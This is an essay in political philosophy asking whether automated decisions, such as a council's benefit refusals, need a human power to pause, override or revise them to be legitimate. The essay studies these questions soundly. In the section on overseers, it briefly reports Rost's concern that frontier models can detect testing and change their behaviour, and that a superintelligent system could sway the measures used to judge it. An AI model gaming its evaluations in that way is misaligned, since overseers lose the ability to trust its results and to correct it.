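# Whether automated decisions need a human power to pause, override or revise them to be legitimate

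## What would make an automated decision legitimate?

An automated decision system is a computer system that makes, or helps make, decisions about people. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sift candidates, and public agencies use them to settle benefit claims. Some follow a few rules that a clerk could apply by hand. Others use machine learning, in which software derives a statistical model from past cases, and even the engineers who built the model may not know why it gave a certain result. Much of the research on automated decision systems is about whether they treat different groups fairly. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates that from the prior question of whether anyone should use such a system at all in a given setting.

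A common response to doubts about legitimacy is to explain each decision to the person it concerns and to publish information about the system. It is harder to say whether this openness is enough when nobody can stop the system or change its decisions. An invented case helps to separate these issues.

### A refused claim

A tenant applies to her city council for housing benefit. The council is the operator, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and it has handed these claims over to software. Two days later the tenant, who is the affected person, receives a letter. Her claim has failed because her income over three months averaged £1,460 a month and the limit is £1,420. The letter lists every payment that went into the sum, the rule that applied, and the income at which she would have qualified. She rings the council. The clerk can see the same figures, but he has no means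 of altering the result, and neither has his manager or any appeal panel or court. (Whether the elected councillors could rewrite the rules for future claims, or drop the software, can stay open for now.)

Suppose one of the payments was a £180 tax refund, which the benefit rules exclude. Without it, her average falls to £1,400 and she qualifies. The refusal is wrong, but the letter is just as clear, and it accurately describes how the mistake came about. So a good explanation can accompany an incorrect decision. Acceptance is a separate matter, because a tenant may accept a wrong refusal if she trusts computers, or reject a correct one if she distrusts the council.

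None of this settles whether the council had the right to decide her claim in this way. Making correct decisions, even reliably, does not give someone the right to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) illustrate this in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* with the example of a friend's finances. Someone with an excellent investment record, who cares about a friend who tends to spend impulsively, would probably manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but still has no right to manage it.

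A decision can also be wrong and still be legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the political philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. A properly constituted tribunal that misreads the tenant's payslips may well have had the right to decide the case, even if it sometimes makes such mistakes. Showing that automated decisions contain errors is therefore not enough to show that they are illegitimate.

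*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines explaining something as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding, not just a feeling of having understood. What counts as justified depends on the audience's goals and abilities. The letter is therefore enough for a tenant who wants to know what income would have qualified, but it doesn't help one who wants to know whether the council may decide claims like this at all.

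### The right to decide

Lazar asks three questions about any power that some people hold over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to hold it. The council might answer that it spends public money on people who need it, that it applies published rules consistently, and that it holds its powers under a law passed by an elected parliament. A good answer to one question does not answer the others. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the "how" question and "authority" for the "who" question, while Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the "who" question. Here, a decision or decision-maker is normatively legitimate if the decision-maker has the right to decide, whatever people believe about it.

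This matters because a power to change decisions looks at first like a "how" matter, and Stone and Mittelstadt list ways of contesting decisions under that heading. Read strictly, their view implies that an appeal would improve the council's conduct without giving the council a right it lacked. But they also allow that whoever grants a power can attach conditions to it, and that using the power in breach of them is illegitimate because it exceeds the grant. If parliament let the council decide claims on the understanding that officials could correct its decisions, the council would exceed its authority by removing those officials. Lazar makes the connection more directly, counting the means to challenge power, alongside proper authority, among the standards that governing power has to meet. He thinks that if power fails to meet them, a moral complaint remains even when the end is very good.

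Automation can also call into question a decision-maker's existing right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an organisation with a legitimate power usually needs no new permission to use it. The power must be justified again when software changes who holds it or what it amounts to. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for decisions about detaining defendants before trial, which gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. The housing case could involve something similar on a small scale. If a contractor's engineers chose how to average irregular earnings, they made benefit policy without being elected or appointed to do so.

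The tenant's consent will not make the decision legitimate, because consent has to be informed and voluntary, and she has no other council to apply to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate low-stakes systems at best. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which the people subject to a power have equal influence over the decision to grant it.

### Believing that a power is rightful

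Perceived legitimacy is the belief, held by the people affected or by the public, that someone exercises a power rightfully. The concept goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it believed it was. He traced this belief to three sources: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in legality. A tenant who accepts a decision because "rules are rules", for example, is trusting in legality. Weber used the concept to explain why regimes are stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that faith in an order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can.

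In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) thinks Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy was close to a disaster. He objects that if legitimacy is just belief, the powerful can manufacture it, and we would have to blame the 1989 collapse of Eastern Europe's communist regimes on poor public relations. He proposes instead that a power is legitimate to the extent that one can justify it in terms of its society's beliefs. For example, he argues that the British electoral system was losing legitimacy before the public noticed, because the country believed in representation and election results had drifted away from the votes cast.

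Beetham sets three tests for legitimate power. It must conform to established rules, those rules must be justified by beliefs that the dominant and the subordinate share, and the subordinate must have shown consent through some recognised act, such as voting or swearing allegiance. The council might pass the first test if the statute permits fully automated refusals. It would have more trouble with the second if most residents, including councillors, think an office should be able to correct its mistakes. Researchers could find out whether residents think this without asking them if the housing system is legitimate, which Beetham regards as a misleading research strategy. His account falls somewhere between the two senses of legitimacy used here, since he judges power by a society's own standards but doesn't assess whether those standards are good.

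Evidence that people believe in an institution's right to decide does not prove that it has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They give reasons to expect more such gaps with automated systems: people seldom re-examine an institution that has become part of daily life, computation seems objective, and many systems are proprietary, so outsiders have little information about them. An institution may also have the right to decide without people accepting it. A council with a sound statutory basis and an excellent appeals panel may still face residents who object to any use of software.

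This distinction affects how to read the empirical research. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Martin and Waldman (2022) used a factorial vignette survey, in which respondents judge short invented scenarios whose details the researchers vary. They varied the importance of the decision, the procedures governing it, the data used and the errors produced. Such a study can show what affects people's opinions, but it cannot show that a system has the right to decide, just as a poll could not show that the tenant's tax refund counts as income.

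Belief in an institution's legitimacy still matters in practice, because institutions that nobody believes in struggle to function. Stone and Mittelstadt also note that campaigners can use public disapproval to oppose systems that should be scrapped.

### Input, process and output

Political scientists also divide legitimacy by the stage of governing at which it arises. In 1970 Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's response to it, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added "throughput" or process legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between those two stages is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. In the housing case, input legitimacy would come from residents electing the councillors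 who set the income limit. Process legitimacy would come from consistent handling of claims and a real hearing for objections, and output legitimacy would come from the money reaching people who would otherwise lose their homes.

Scholars often suppose that good results can make up for thin participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that good procedures cannot make up for bad results or a lack of voter participation in this way, although corrupt or incompetent procedures can discredit everything else. Part of this argument is about what people will believe rather than about normative legitimacy, since Schmidt reasons that theorists would have a hard time convincing the public that better procedure offsets bad policy.

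Her discussion of transparency applies more directly to the tenant's letter. On the account Schmidt reports, accountability requires both transparency and a forum that scrutinises the decision-maker. The tenant has the information but does not have such a forum.

Schmidt developed the scheme for the European Union. It transfers easily enough to government but fits private bodies less well, since a bank's borrowers do not elect its board. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, find that algorithms threaten all three kinds of legitimacy and that no single remedy deals with every threat. They recommend a mix of remedies, including legal structures, civic participation and closer monitoring. If they are right, a power to change decisions could repair the process without fixing a defect in input or output.

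### Pausing, overriding and revising

The phrase "a human in the loop" covers several powers. Pausing means halting a system, or the effects of its decisions, while someone examines it. Overriding means replacing the system's output in a particular case with a different decision. Revising means changing a past decision after review, or changing the rule or model that produced it. Together, these make up the power to intervene. Overriding and revising overlap when an appeal panel replaces a refusal with an award, and which label we use in that case matters little.

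| Power | On one decision | On the system | On the underlying rule | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold back the refusal while someone checks the payslips | Switch off the software during an investigation | Suspend the income limit | Operator, court, regulator or legislature; the affected person, where lodging an appeal suspends the decision |
| Override | Award the benefit although the output is a refusal | Does not apply | Does not apply | Operator's staff; an appeal body or court, if the affected person brings the case |
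| Revise | Reopen the refusal and pay the arrears | Correct the code or retrain the model | Raise the limit, or change what counts as income | For one decision: operator, appeal body or court. For the system: operator, or a regulator or court by order. For the rule: whoever made it, often a legislature; a court may strike it down |

The affected person rarely holds the power to pause, override or revise a decision herself. She may have contestability, the ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. A complaints line staffed by people who can only read the letter back to her does not provide this. Recourse means steps she can take to get a better decision next time, such as working fewer hours, and it assumes that the current refusal is correct. Human oversight means supervision by people who work for the operator, and it can happen without her requesting it or knowing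 about it.

From here on, an explanation means an account given to someone of how or why a particular decision was made. Disclosure means information about the system as a whole, such as a public register entry, an audit or an impact assessment. The council could publish all of these and the clerk would still have no explanation to give over the telephone.

### What the claim could mean

A condition is necessary if a thing cannot be so without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself. Filing a claim is necessary for getting housing benefit but far from sufficient. Debates about automated decisions often confuse the two. Lazar argues that the ability to explain is necessary for legitimate governing power, which can be true even if that ability is far from sufficient. Even if the tenant's letter was not enough, it would not follow that somebody must be able to override the refusal, since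 something else might supply what is missing. A power to intervene could also be necessary without adding much legitimacy by itself. The council is no more legitimate, for example, if a clerk uses that power to override refusals for his friends.

The claim that legitimacy requires a power to intervene comes in at least three versions:

- The override version: every decision must be open to override.
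- The challenge version: every decision must be open to later challenge, before someone who can change it.
- The system version: someone must be able to stop or change the system or its rules, even if individual decisions stand.

The council's arrangement fails under the override and challenge versions. Under the system version, it passes if the councillors can withdraw the software or amend the rules, which was left open earlier, and fails if they can't. Even if it passes, the tenant gets no benefit from that this month.

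The three versions can't be ranked from strict to lenient, because a system can meet one without meeting the others. A council might let clerks override any output but offer no appeal, or it might run a strong appeals panel whose members never see a case until the refusal has taken effect. In either case, the council might have no contractual right to alter the model. A counterexample to one version also need not refute the others. For example, a single legitimate decision that nobody could override would refute only the override version.

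Lazar's view does not fit neatly under any of them. He writes that legitimate power needs mechanisms through which either the individuals harmed by a decision or the people's representatives can challenge it, and can ultimately replace those in charge. This seems to allow a decision to be legitimate even if the tenant cannot appeal it, provided that voters can remove the councillors. But he also holds that anyone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves, and a defence is of little use to the tenant unless somebody who hears it can act on it.

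## Why might reasons without remedies be insufficient?

Catherine Taylor, who lives in Arkansas, applied for a job at the Red Cross and received a rejection letter. Her background report listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine, which had been brought against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, trace the mistake to ChoicePoint, the company that supplied the report. ChoicePoint had enough information to tell the two women apart, but its "instant" product did not use it. Finding out what had happened did little to help Taylor, because ChoicePoint said that it could not alter its data sources, so the next employer to order an instant report would see the same charge. She later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. One of them, PublicData.com, had a policy of not changing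 records when people pointed out errors.

Taylor's knowledge was still worth something, because she at least knew what she had to disprove. Carmen Arroyo did not have that advantage when she wanted her severely injured son to move into her flat. The building's manager screened him with a product called CrimSAFE, and the report showed a disqualifying criminal record without giving any details. He had never been convicted of a crime, but Arroyo did not know enough to dispute the result. Rubel and his co-authors also think that people have a claim to information about such systems even when they cannot act on it, because it helps them understand the world and their place in it. We can accept this and still think that Taylor lacked something that no further explanation could have given her. There are four arguments about what was missing, and they support different versions of the claim that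 legitimacy requires a power to intervene.

### Accountability

People often use "accountability" as another word for openness. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives it a narrower meaning. For him it is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps. The argument from accountability is then:

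1. A power over other people is legitimate only if whoever holds it is accountable for its use.
2. Nobody is accountable unless a forum can question them, judge their conduct and expose them to possible consequences.
3. An explanation provides information and perhaps an opening for debate, but no consequences.
4. So explanations cannot make a power legitimate by themselves.

Bovens supplies only the second premise, because he is defining accountability. The idea that legitimate power requires accountability comes from elsewhere, such as Lazar's standards for governing power. Some scholars dispute the second premise because they think reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens replies that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes accountability from a "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because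 ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are still good at securing redress.

The main difficulty is that a decision-maker can face consequences without the decision changing. Bovens counts vetoes, which let a forum block or amend a decision, as consequences, but he also counts fines, resignations and bad publicity. Suppose the council's head of housing has to explain to a committee why the tenant was refused housing benefit, explains it poorly and resigns. The council has informed, debated and faced judgement, but the tenant still has no housing benefit. Bovens also regards accountability as retrospective and separates it from control, which includes giving orders in advance. On his definition, a council could be fully accountable for a system even if all the system's decisions were final.

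A defender can reply that accountability affects what happens next. Bovens notes that officials who expect a bad judgement often adjust their policies beforehand, and that parliaments can amend a minister's mandate afterwards. But this works only if someone can change the system. If the council had signed away the right to alter its software, the committee could keep punishing people for wrongful refusals without reducing the number of such refusals. It might also struggle to identify the right people to punish. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Using a software contractor involves even more people. Bovens notes that forums can avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation responsible.

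The accountability argument therefore supports the system version of the necessity claim. To support the challenge version, it would also need the premise that the council owes redress to the particular person it wronged.

### Non-domination

Republican political philosophers care less about how powerful people behave than about whether anyone can stop them. For Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican, a person is free when nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in her life. The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. He lets her do as she likes, but she is still unfree, because she depends on his staying kind. Applied to automated decisions, the argument goes:

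1. Someone who can interfere in a person's life without any control on her part dominates her, even if they always treat her well.
2. She has control only if she can contest what they do and get it checked.
3. An explanation does not enable her to do either.
4. So a decision-maker who only explains still dominates her.

This becomes an argument about legitimacy if we add that a government has no right to dominate its citizens. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports Pettit's view that state coercion avoids domination only when citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power. Even if the council's system never made a mistake, the tenant would be in the position of the slave with the kind master, at least as far as her rent was concerned.

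One might object that people can dominate others too. If a clerk can override the software whenever he sees fit, whether the tenant keeps her home depends on his mood. A published rule that no official can bend would protect her from that, which is why many people value the rule of law.

I think the objection succeeds against the override version, but not against the argument as a whole. Pettit's condition concerns who controls a power, not whether a person or a machine applies it. A clerk with unreviewed discretion fails the condition, and a rigid rule can too, because the tenant may have no influence over whoever chose the rule and can replace it. Non-domination therefore supports the challenge version for individual decisions, since the affected person can start a challenge herself. It also supports a form of the system version in which residents share control over the rules. The argument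 is weaker for people who can easily go elsewhere, such as an applicant who can try another bank, than for the tenant, who has only one council.

### A hearing that can change something

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped people's welfare payments. The city sent recipients a letter explaining why officials proposed to end their payments. Recipients could reply in writing to a more senior official and have a full hearing after the payments stopped. The Court held that this was not enough, because someone who was eligible might lose the means to live while waiting for the hearing. It ruled that recipients were entitled to put their case in person to an impartial decision-maker before the city cut them off. The Court also observed that people replying in writing cannot adapt their arguments to whatever seems to matter to the official.

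That observation assumes that the official might change his mind. The general argument is that when a decision threatens something a person badly needs, she is entitled to a hearing before it becomes final, and that the hearing must be held by someone her evidence could persuade to decide differently. So somebody must have the power to change the decision. The clerk who reads the tenant's letter back to her over the telephone may be patient and sympathetic, but he is not giving her a hearing in this sense.

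Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) applied this concern to automated government. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), she argued that automation upends the traditional safeguards, so agencies need new ones suited to making decisions and rules through code. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted in Lyons, Velloso and Miller's *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), questions whether a private company can provide adequate process when its interests differ from its users'. Companies also make far more decisions than any court could hear, but a remedy is still possible. Under US law, for example, a credit-card issuer must investigate a charge that a customer disputes in time, and it cannot try to collect the disputed amount while it does so.

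The best objection comes from a later decision of the same Court, Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability payments without holding an oral hearing first. The Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. If hearings only prevent errors, a sufficiently accurate system might make them a waste of money. However, Eldridge could still have a full hearing later, and would receive back payments if he won. The ruling affected when he got his hearing, but did not remove anyone's power to reverse the decision to stop his payments.

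So the argument supports the challenge version, along with a power to pause decisions for people who cannot wait. It has little bearing on the system version. The tenant is entitled to argue that her tax refund does not count as income, but nobody owes her a personal hearing on whether £1,420 is the right limit, because the limit affects every resident and is for the councillors to decide.

### Cases nobody foresaw

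With the tax refund, the software misapplied a sound rule, but sometimes the rule itself is the problem. Suppose a tenant's former partner accidentally pays £600 into her account and she returns it the next day. If the rules count every payment received, software that followed them perfectly would refuse her claim. Aristotle argued that legislators have to write laws in general terms, which will not fit every case. When a law doesn't fit, he thought, someone should decide the case as the legislators would have if they had known of it.

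People who write a rule, or train a model on past cases, know that it will give the wrong result in some cases, but they don't know which, so they can't write in all the exceptions beforehand. If they leave no way to correct those results, they knowingly impose unjustifiable losses on some people. This is clearly bad policy, but it is less clearly illegitimate, because a legitimate tribunal can also make mistakes. The argument also needs the premise that the right to decide does not include a right to make one's mistakes permanent. I find that premise plausible for housing benefit and much less so for music recommendations.

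Reviewers also make mistakes, so a power to correct errors can add to them. For example, the rules might give the wrong result in 100 of the 10,000 claims the council receives. If clerks review every claim, they might fix 60 of the wrong results but wrongly override 2% of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 198. The council would then have 238 wrong decisions instead of 100.

This depends heavily on which cases reach a reviewer. Suppose instead that clerks only look at a claim when the tenant asks, and that 400 tenants do, including 80 of the 100 with wrong results. With the same rates of success and error, the clerks correct 48 wrong results and wrongly change about 6 correct ones, leaving about 58 wrong decisions. These numbers are invented, and how real reviewers perform is an empirical question. But the example illustrates why fallibility supports having some route to correction, though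 not necessarily the override version. That route might be an appeal, or an amendment to the rule once the first bad case is discovered, and the best choice depends on how often each would go wrong.

### From explanation to contestation

More practical work on the governance of algorithms has reached similar conclusions. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's *Beyond explainability* (2021) argues that explanations are useful but not enough to make high-stakes systems legitimate, which should also be justifiable and contestable. An explanation describes how the system reached its result. A justification uses a standard outside the system to argue that the result is right, and a contestation uses such a standard to argue that it is wrong. The tenant's letter explains the refusal by listing her payments. To contest the refusal, she would point to the rule that excludes tax refunds. If she didn't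 know that rule, even a complete explanation of how the software works would not help her find the mistake.

Reasons for a decision can show a person what kind of argument to make against it, but not who has to listen. Lyons and colleagues say that contestability also requires a way for people to contest a decision and a process for reviewing it. They studied 65 responses to the Australian government's 2019 proposal for an AI ethics framework, which included contestability among its eight principles. The respondents disagreed about what contestability was, but they generally saw it as a way to protect individuals and thought it needed the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most came from universities and the private sector, so the study gives little evidence of what people affected by automated decisions want.

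The Australian proposal would let a person challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. A tenant who challenges the output argues that her claim should have been decided differently. She could also challenge the use, arguing that the council shouldn't be deciding claims with this software at all. An appeal panel that can only award benefits couldn't stop the council from using it.

Abiri's three principles for regulating AI cover both reasons and remedies. Integration means making AI rules in institutions that a society already treats as authoritative, such as a legislature or a public agency. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that local people recognise and can learn to use. Contestation means offering a "credible second look", with accessible ways to complain, impartial reviewers, published deadlines and remedies that can change the rules as well as the result. He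 insists that the company under review must not decide which cases the reviewers may hear, and that reviewers must have access to the full record.

Abiri seems to consider remedies more essential than detailed explanations. When a company cannot explain each decision, he accepts substitutes, such as published principles for the whole system and short letters giving reasons for important decisions, but he accepts no substitute for effective review. He warns that if appeals never change anything, the public will learn that the process is a performance. He also thinks appeals have limits. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may improve how Meta uses its power over speech, but it can't show why Meta should have that power.

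However, Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy. He claims that people are more likely to recognise a power as rightful when they can challenge it. Some of his evidence suggests that this belief can grow without remedies. He cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that Chinese respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when the policies had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair procedure, such as giving people a voice, had a larger effect. So contestation may well be a good way to win acceptance, but it is not the only one.

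### Overseers who cannot follow the system

The arguments so far assume that a reviewer can tell whether a decision was wrong. Rost asks what happens when systems become much more capable than the people overseeing them. He argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. For example, legislators know less economics than a central bank's staff, but they can still hold the bank to account by checking whether it has met its inflation target, questioning its governor and appointing a new one. If one of these checks fails, the others still work. Rost thinks the checks would fail together with a superintelligent system, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system does.

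He distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. People cannot see an opaque system's reasoning, perhaps because the maker claims a trade secret or because nobody has built the tools to inspect it. They could not follow an incomprehensible system's reasoning even with full access to it. Better disclosure or research may fix opacity, but won't fix incomprehensibility.

A companion paper, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for early signs of this in existing institutions. Rost rates six arrangements on six conditions for legitimate authority. Three of the conditions are most relevant here. What he calls "legitimacy" is narrower than normative legitimacy, and requires an arrangement to offer reasons that the people it binds could accept. Non-domination requires that affected people can contest decisions. Corrigibility requires that someone outside has the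 authority to correct or halt the system. Rost proposes that the first two will weaken sooner as systems become more capable, because they depend on people understanding what the system is doing. Corrigibility should hold up better, since a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system at all. His ratings for these conditions were:

| Arrangement | Acceptable reasons ("legitimacy") | Non-domination | Corrigibility |
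|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections (as an analogy) | Adequate | Strained | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained |

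The medical-device regulator fits the proposal well. It oversees more than 1,250 AI devices, and Rost rates its corrigibility as strong because it has a legal power to recall them. But the UK institute, which tests some of the most capable systems, counts against the proposal. It fails the corrigibility condition because it cannot require changes to a model or block its release. Rost also concedes that a reviewer might rate the companies' commitments as failing on corrigibility, since only the companies can correct their models. On that reading, no outsider has the power to intervene in either of the cases with the most capable AI.

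In the sentencing case, reasons and contestation are already weaker than corrigibility, but a gap in capability cannot explain why. The best-known tool, COMPAS, is a simple statistical model that predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do. Rost instead blames trade secrecy and a lack of ways to challenge the scores. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis, since he devised the framework and was the only rater. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest legal powers, so six cases can't show whether capability or weak legal powers explain the pattern. For now, the ratings reflect who has been willing to pass laws more than what people can understand.

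People can switch a system off without understanding it, but that power alone may not help make decisions legitimate. A person who halts a system or reverses its decisions with no basis for judging them is using arbitrary power of their own. Rost makes the related point that a formal power to override a superintelligent system is insufficient if people can't use it in practice.

I think Rost's contrast between following a system's reasoning and intervening from outside leaves out a common third possibility, judging the decision on its merits. The clerk who reopens the tenant's claim can use her payslips and the benefit rules to see that the tax refund should not count, even if he knows nothing about the code. This is much harder when there is nothing to check the output against. A judge with a COMPAS score cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend. In State v. Loomis (2016), the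 Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use these scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not treat the score as decisive. The warnings give a judge a reason to be cautious but no way to tell which scores are wrong. She can still weigh the other evidence about the defendant, but she would be guessing if she departed from the score because of the warning alone.

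Overseers can also judge a system by its results. Rost discusses Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have, which is something they can assess from its track record. If the council's software refused three times as many claims from similar applicants as its clerks used to, a regulator would have a good reason to pause it, even without knowing how it worked. But this requires results that the regulator can measure independently. Housing software meets this requirement, whereas Rost fears that a superintelligent system could influence the measures people used to assess it. He cites evidence that current frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

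So a power to intervene need not be arbitrary even if its holder cannot follow the system's reasoning, as long as they have some independent evidence about the case or the results. How much evidence they need depends on how they want to intervene. The regulator's figures might justify a pause, but they would not show which tenants should have received benefits. A pause can also do harm if switching off the software delays the rent of everyone whose claim succeeded.

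However, Rost's framework can't establish that legitimacy requires a power to intervene, because it includes corrigibility and contestation as necessary conditions from the start. Rost considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic and republican theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This shows that not everything fails them, but it doesn't justify including those two conditions. The argument from domination similarly starts from the premise that uncontrolled power is objectionable. Someone who thinks that prior authorisation or a good enough explanation can establish the right to decide would reject these premises.

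## Can a decision nobody may change still be legitimate?

Suppose the council has 40 new flats and 300 households with equally good claims to one. It decides to draw lots, publishes the method in advance, and makes the result binding on everyone, including the head of housing. Few people would deny that the council had the right to allocate the flats this way, even though 260 households would be disappointed. The draw would be less fair if an official could swap the winners afterwards.

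This is a problem for the override version of the claim, which requires every decision to be open to override. It does not help the council defend the refusal of the tenant's housing benefit, because that decision was not made by lot. Several other arguments for letting decisions stand do apply to cases like hers.

### Rules that voters have authorised

Legislatures constantly settle cases they will never see. If parliament sets the pension age at 67, an exhausted 66-year-old doesn't get a pension, and no official has to hear why she deserves one. The legal scholar Aziz Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that American law entitles nobody to an individual hearing on legislation, even when it dramatically changes their rights.

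There is also a democratic reason to forbid officials to depart from a rule. According to *Public Conception of Political Authority*, officials have legitimate authority when they act in the citizens' name, under rules that reflect the citizens' perspective. A clerk who sets such a rule aside replaces the citizens' view with his own. So if elected representatives choose a fixed rule or a lottery and forbid officials to depart from it, the results seem legitimate.

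Much of this is right, but the authorisation has to remain in force. Lazar compares it with consent, which people can withdraw. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The constables cannot show anyone that they have authority, and he concludes that the town has failed to give them any. The problem is the secrecy rather than the random draw, because residents have to know what they have authorised, partly so that they can change their minds. A parliament that permanently handed housing claims to software would be relying on today's voters' authorisation to bind people who had no say in it.

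The lottery also differs from a benefit claim. Rawls observed that a fair lottery has no right result apart from the one the draw produces, whereas a trial can convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the procedure. A housing claim can go wrong in the same way. The tenant qualified under the rule parliament passed, so the council can't justify refusing her by saying that parliament chose the rule. Parliament could go further and make the software's output final even when it contradicts the rule, but it would need a reason, such as consistency or an end to disputes.

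### Treating people alike

Consistency is probably the most popular reason for not letting officials override automated decisions. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, describes a commissioner whose role gives her a reason not to favour anyone in her official duties. Following Joseph Raz, he calls this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The commissioner may care a great deal about a friend's application, but she has to disregard that. Officials don't always manage this, and they can't use an override to help their friends if the software doesn't allow one.

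Huq offers some evidence from American federal courts, where judges used to have to follow sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and the differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. In one study, a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could expect up to six months more in prison. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. Huq concedes that whether a disparity is unjust depends on what punishment is for, but it is hard to think of a good purpose the racial disparities would serve.

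The council should take this evidence seriously before it lets clerks override decisions freely. But the Supreme Court also rejected closer appellate scrutiny of sentences outside the guidelines, and judges gained discretion without a matching increase in supervision. The evidence therefore shows little about what happens when reviewers must give reasons and apply them in the next case.

Refusing to correct mistakes can also treat like cases differently. Suppose the tenant's neighbour has the same £1,400 of countable income but received no tax refund. The software would pay the neighbour and refuse the tenant. Correcting the tenant's claim would remove that inequality, provided the council also looked for everyone else who had received a refund.

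Some people don't fit the rule used to decide their case. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are, and how much harm they could do. On this approach, a rough rule may be good enough for library fines but not for evictions. The council can allow exceptions without leaving them to each clerk's sympathies if it publishes the grounds for an exception and applies them to everyone.

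### Every appeal has to end

If a decision had to be open to challenge to be legitimate, an appeal panel's decision would have to be open to challenge too, and so would the decision on that challenge. No legal system works this way, because people need to know at some point whether they can sign a lease or spend their money, and each extra hearing uses resources. Huq cites Judge Henry Friendly's view that the cost of another safeguard eventually outweighs its benefit. He also notes that the US Supreme Court has been reluctant to recognise a personal right to a true decision, even in death penalty cases.

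So a decision doesn't have to stay open to revision forever to be legitimate. But someone who has used up their appeals is in a very different position from the tenant, who never had one. The judges on a final court hear both sides and could decide either way. Legal systems also tend to keep some route open for exceptional cases. In Herrera v. Collins (1993), which Huq cites, the Supreme Court refused to reopen a death sentence despite late evidence of innocence, but pointed out that the prisoner could still ask for clemency.

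Acquittals are a harder case for the view that legitimate decisions must be open to appeal. When an American jury finds a defendant not guilty, no judge or prosecutor can reverse the verdict, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes acquittals illegitimate. One explanation is that the verdict protects the person who had the most to lose. Another is that both sides were heard before the jury decided.

The second explanation suggests that the challenge version, which requires every decision to be open to later challenge, should also accept a chance to challenge the decision before it is final. The council could send the tenant a draft calculation, give her two weeks to dispute it before an official who can change it, and then make the result final. If she has a real chance to point out the tax refund then, it is hard to see why she must have another later. She might still have a complaint if the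 mistake came to light only later, which is why courts often make exceptions for fraud or important new evidence.

### When the system has better judgement

Raz's "service conception" of authority seems to defend accurate systems more directly. It holds that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have, which it does if they do better by following its instructions than by judging for themselves. The instructions then replace those reasons in their deliberations, because people who kept going back to their own judgement would lose the benefit.

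Suppose again that the software gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, and that clerks working alone would get 600 wrong. A clerk who overruled the software whenever he disagreed would make the same decisions he would have made alone, including all 600 mistakes. If he wants to pay the people who qualify, he should generally defer to the software.

This is a good argument about what the clerk should do, but the tenant is in a different position. The refusal determines what she receives rather than telling her what to do, and the council needs a right to make that decision. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, warns against confusing political legitimacy with political authority, and regards legitimacy as the more central notion for judging political power. Showing that a clerk should follow accurate advice doesn't establish the council's right to impose the result on the tenant.

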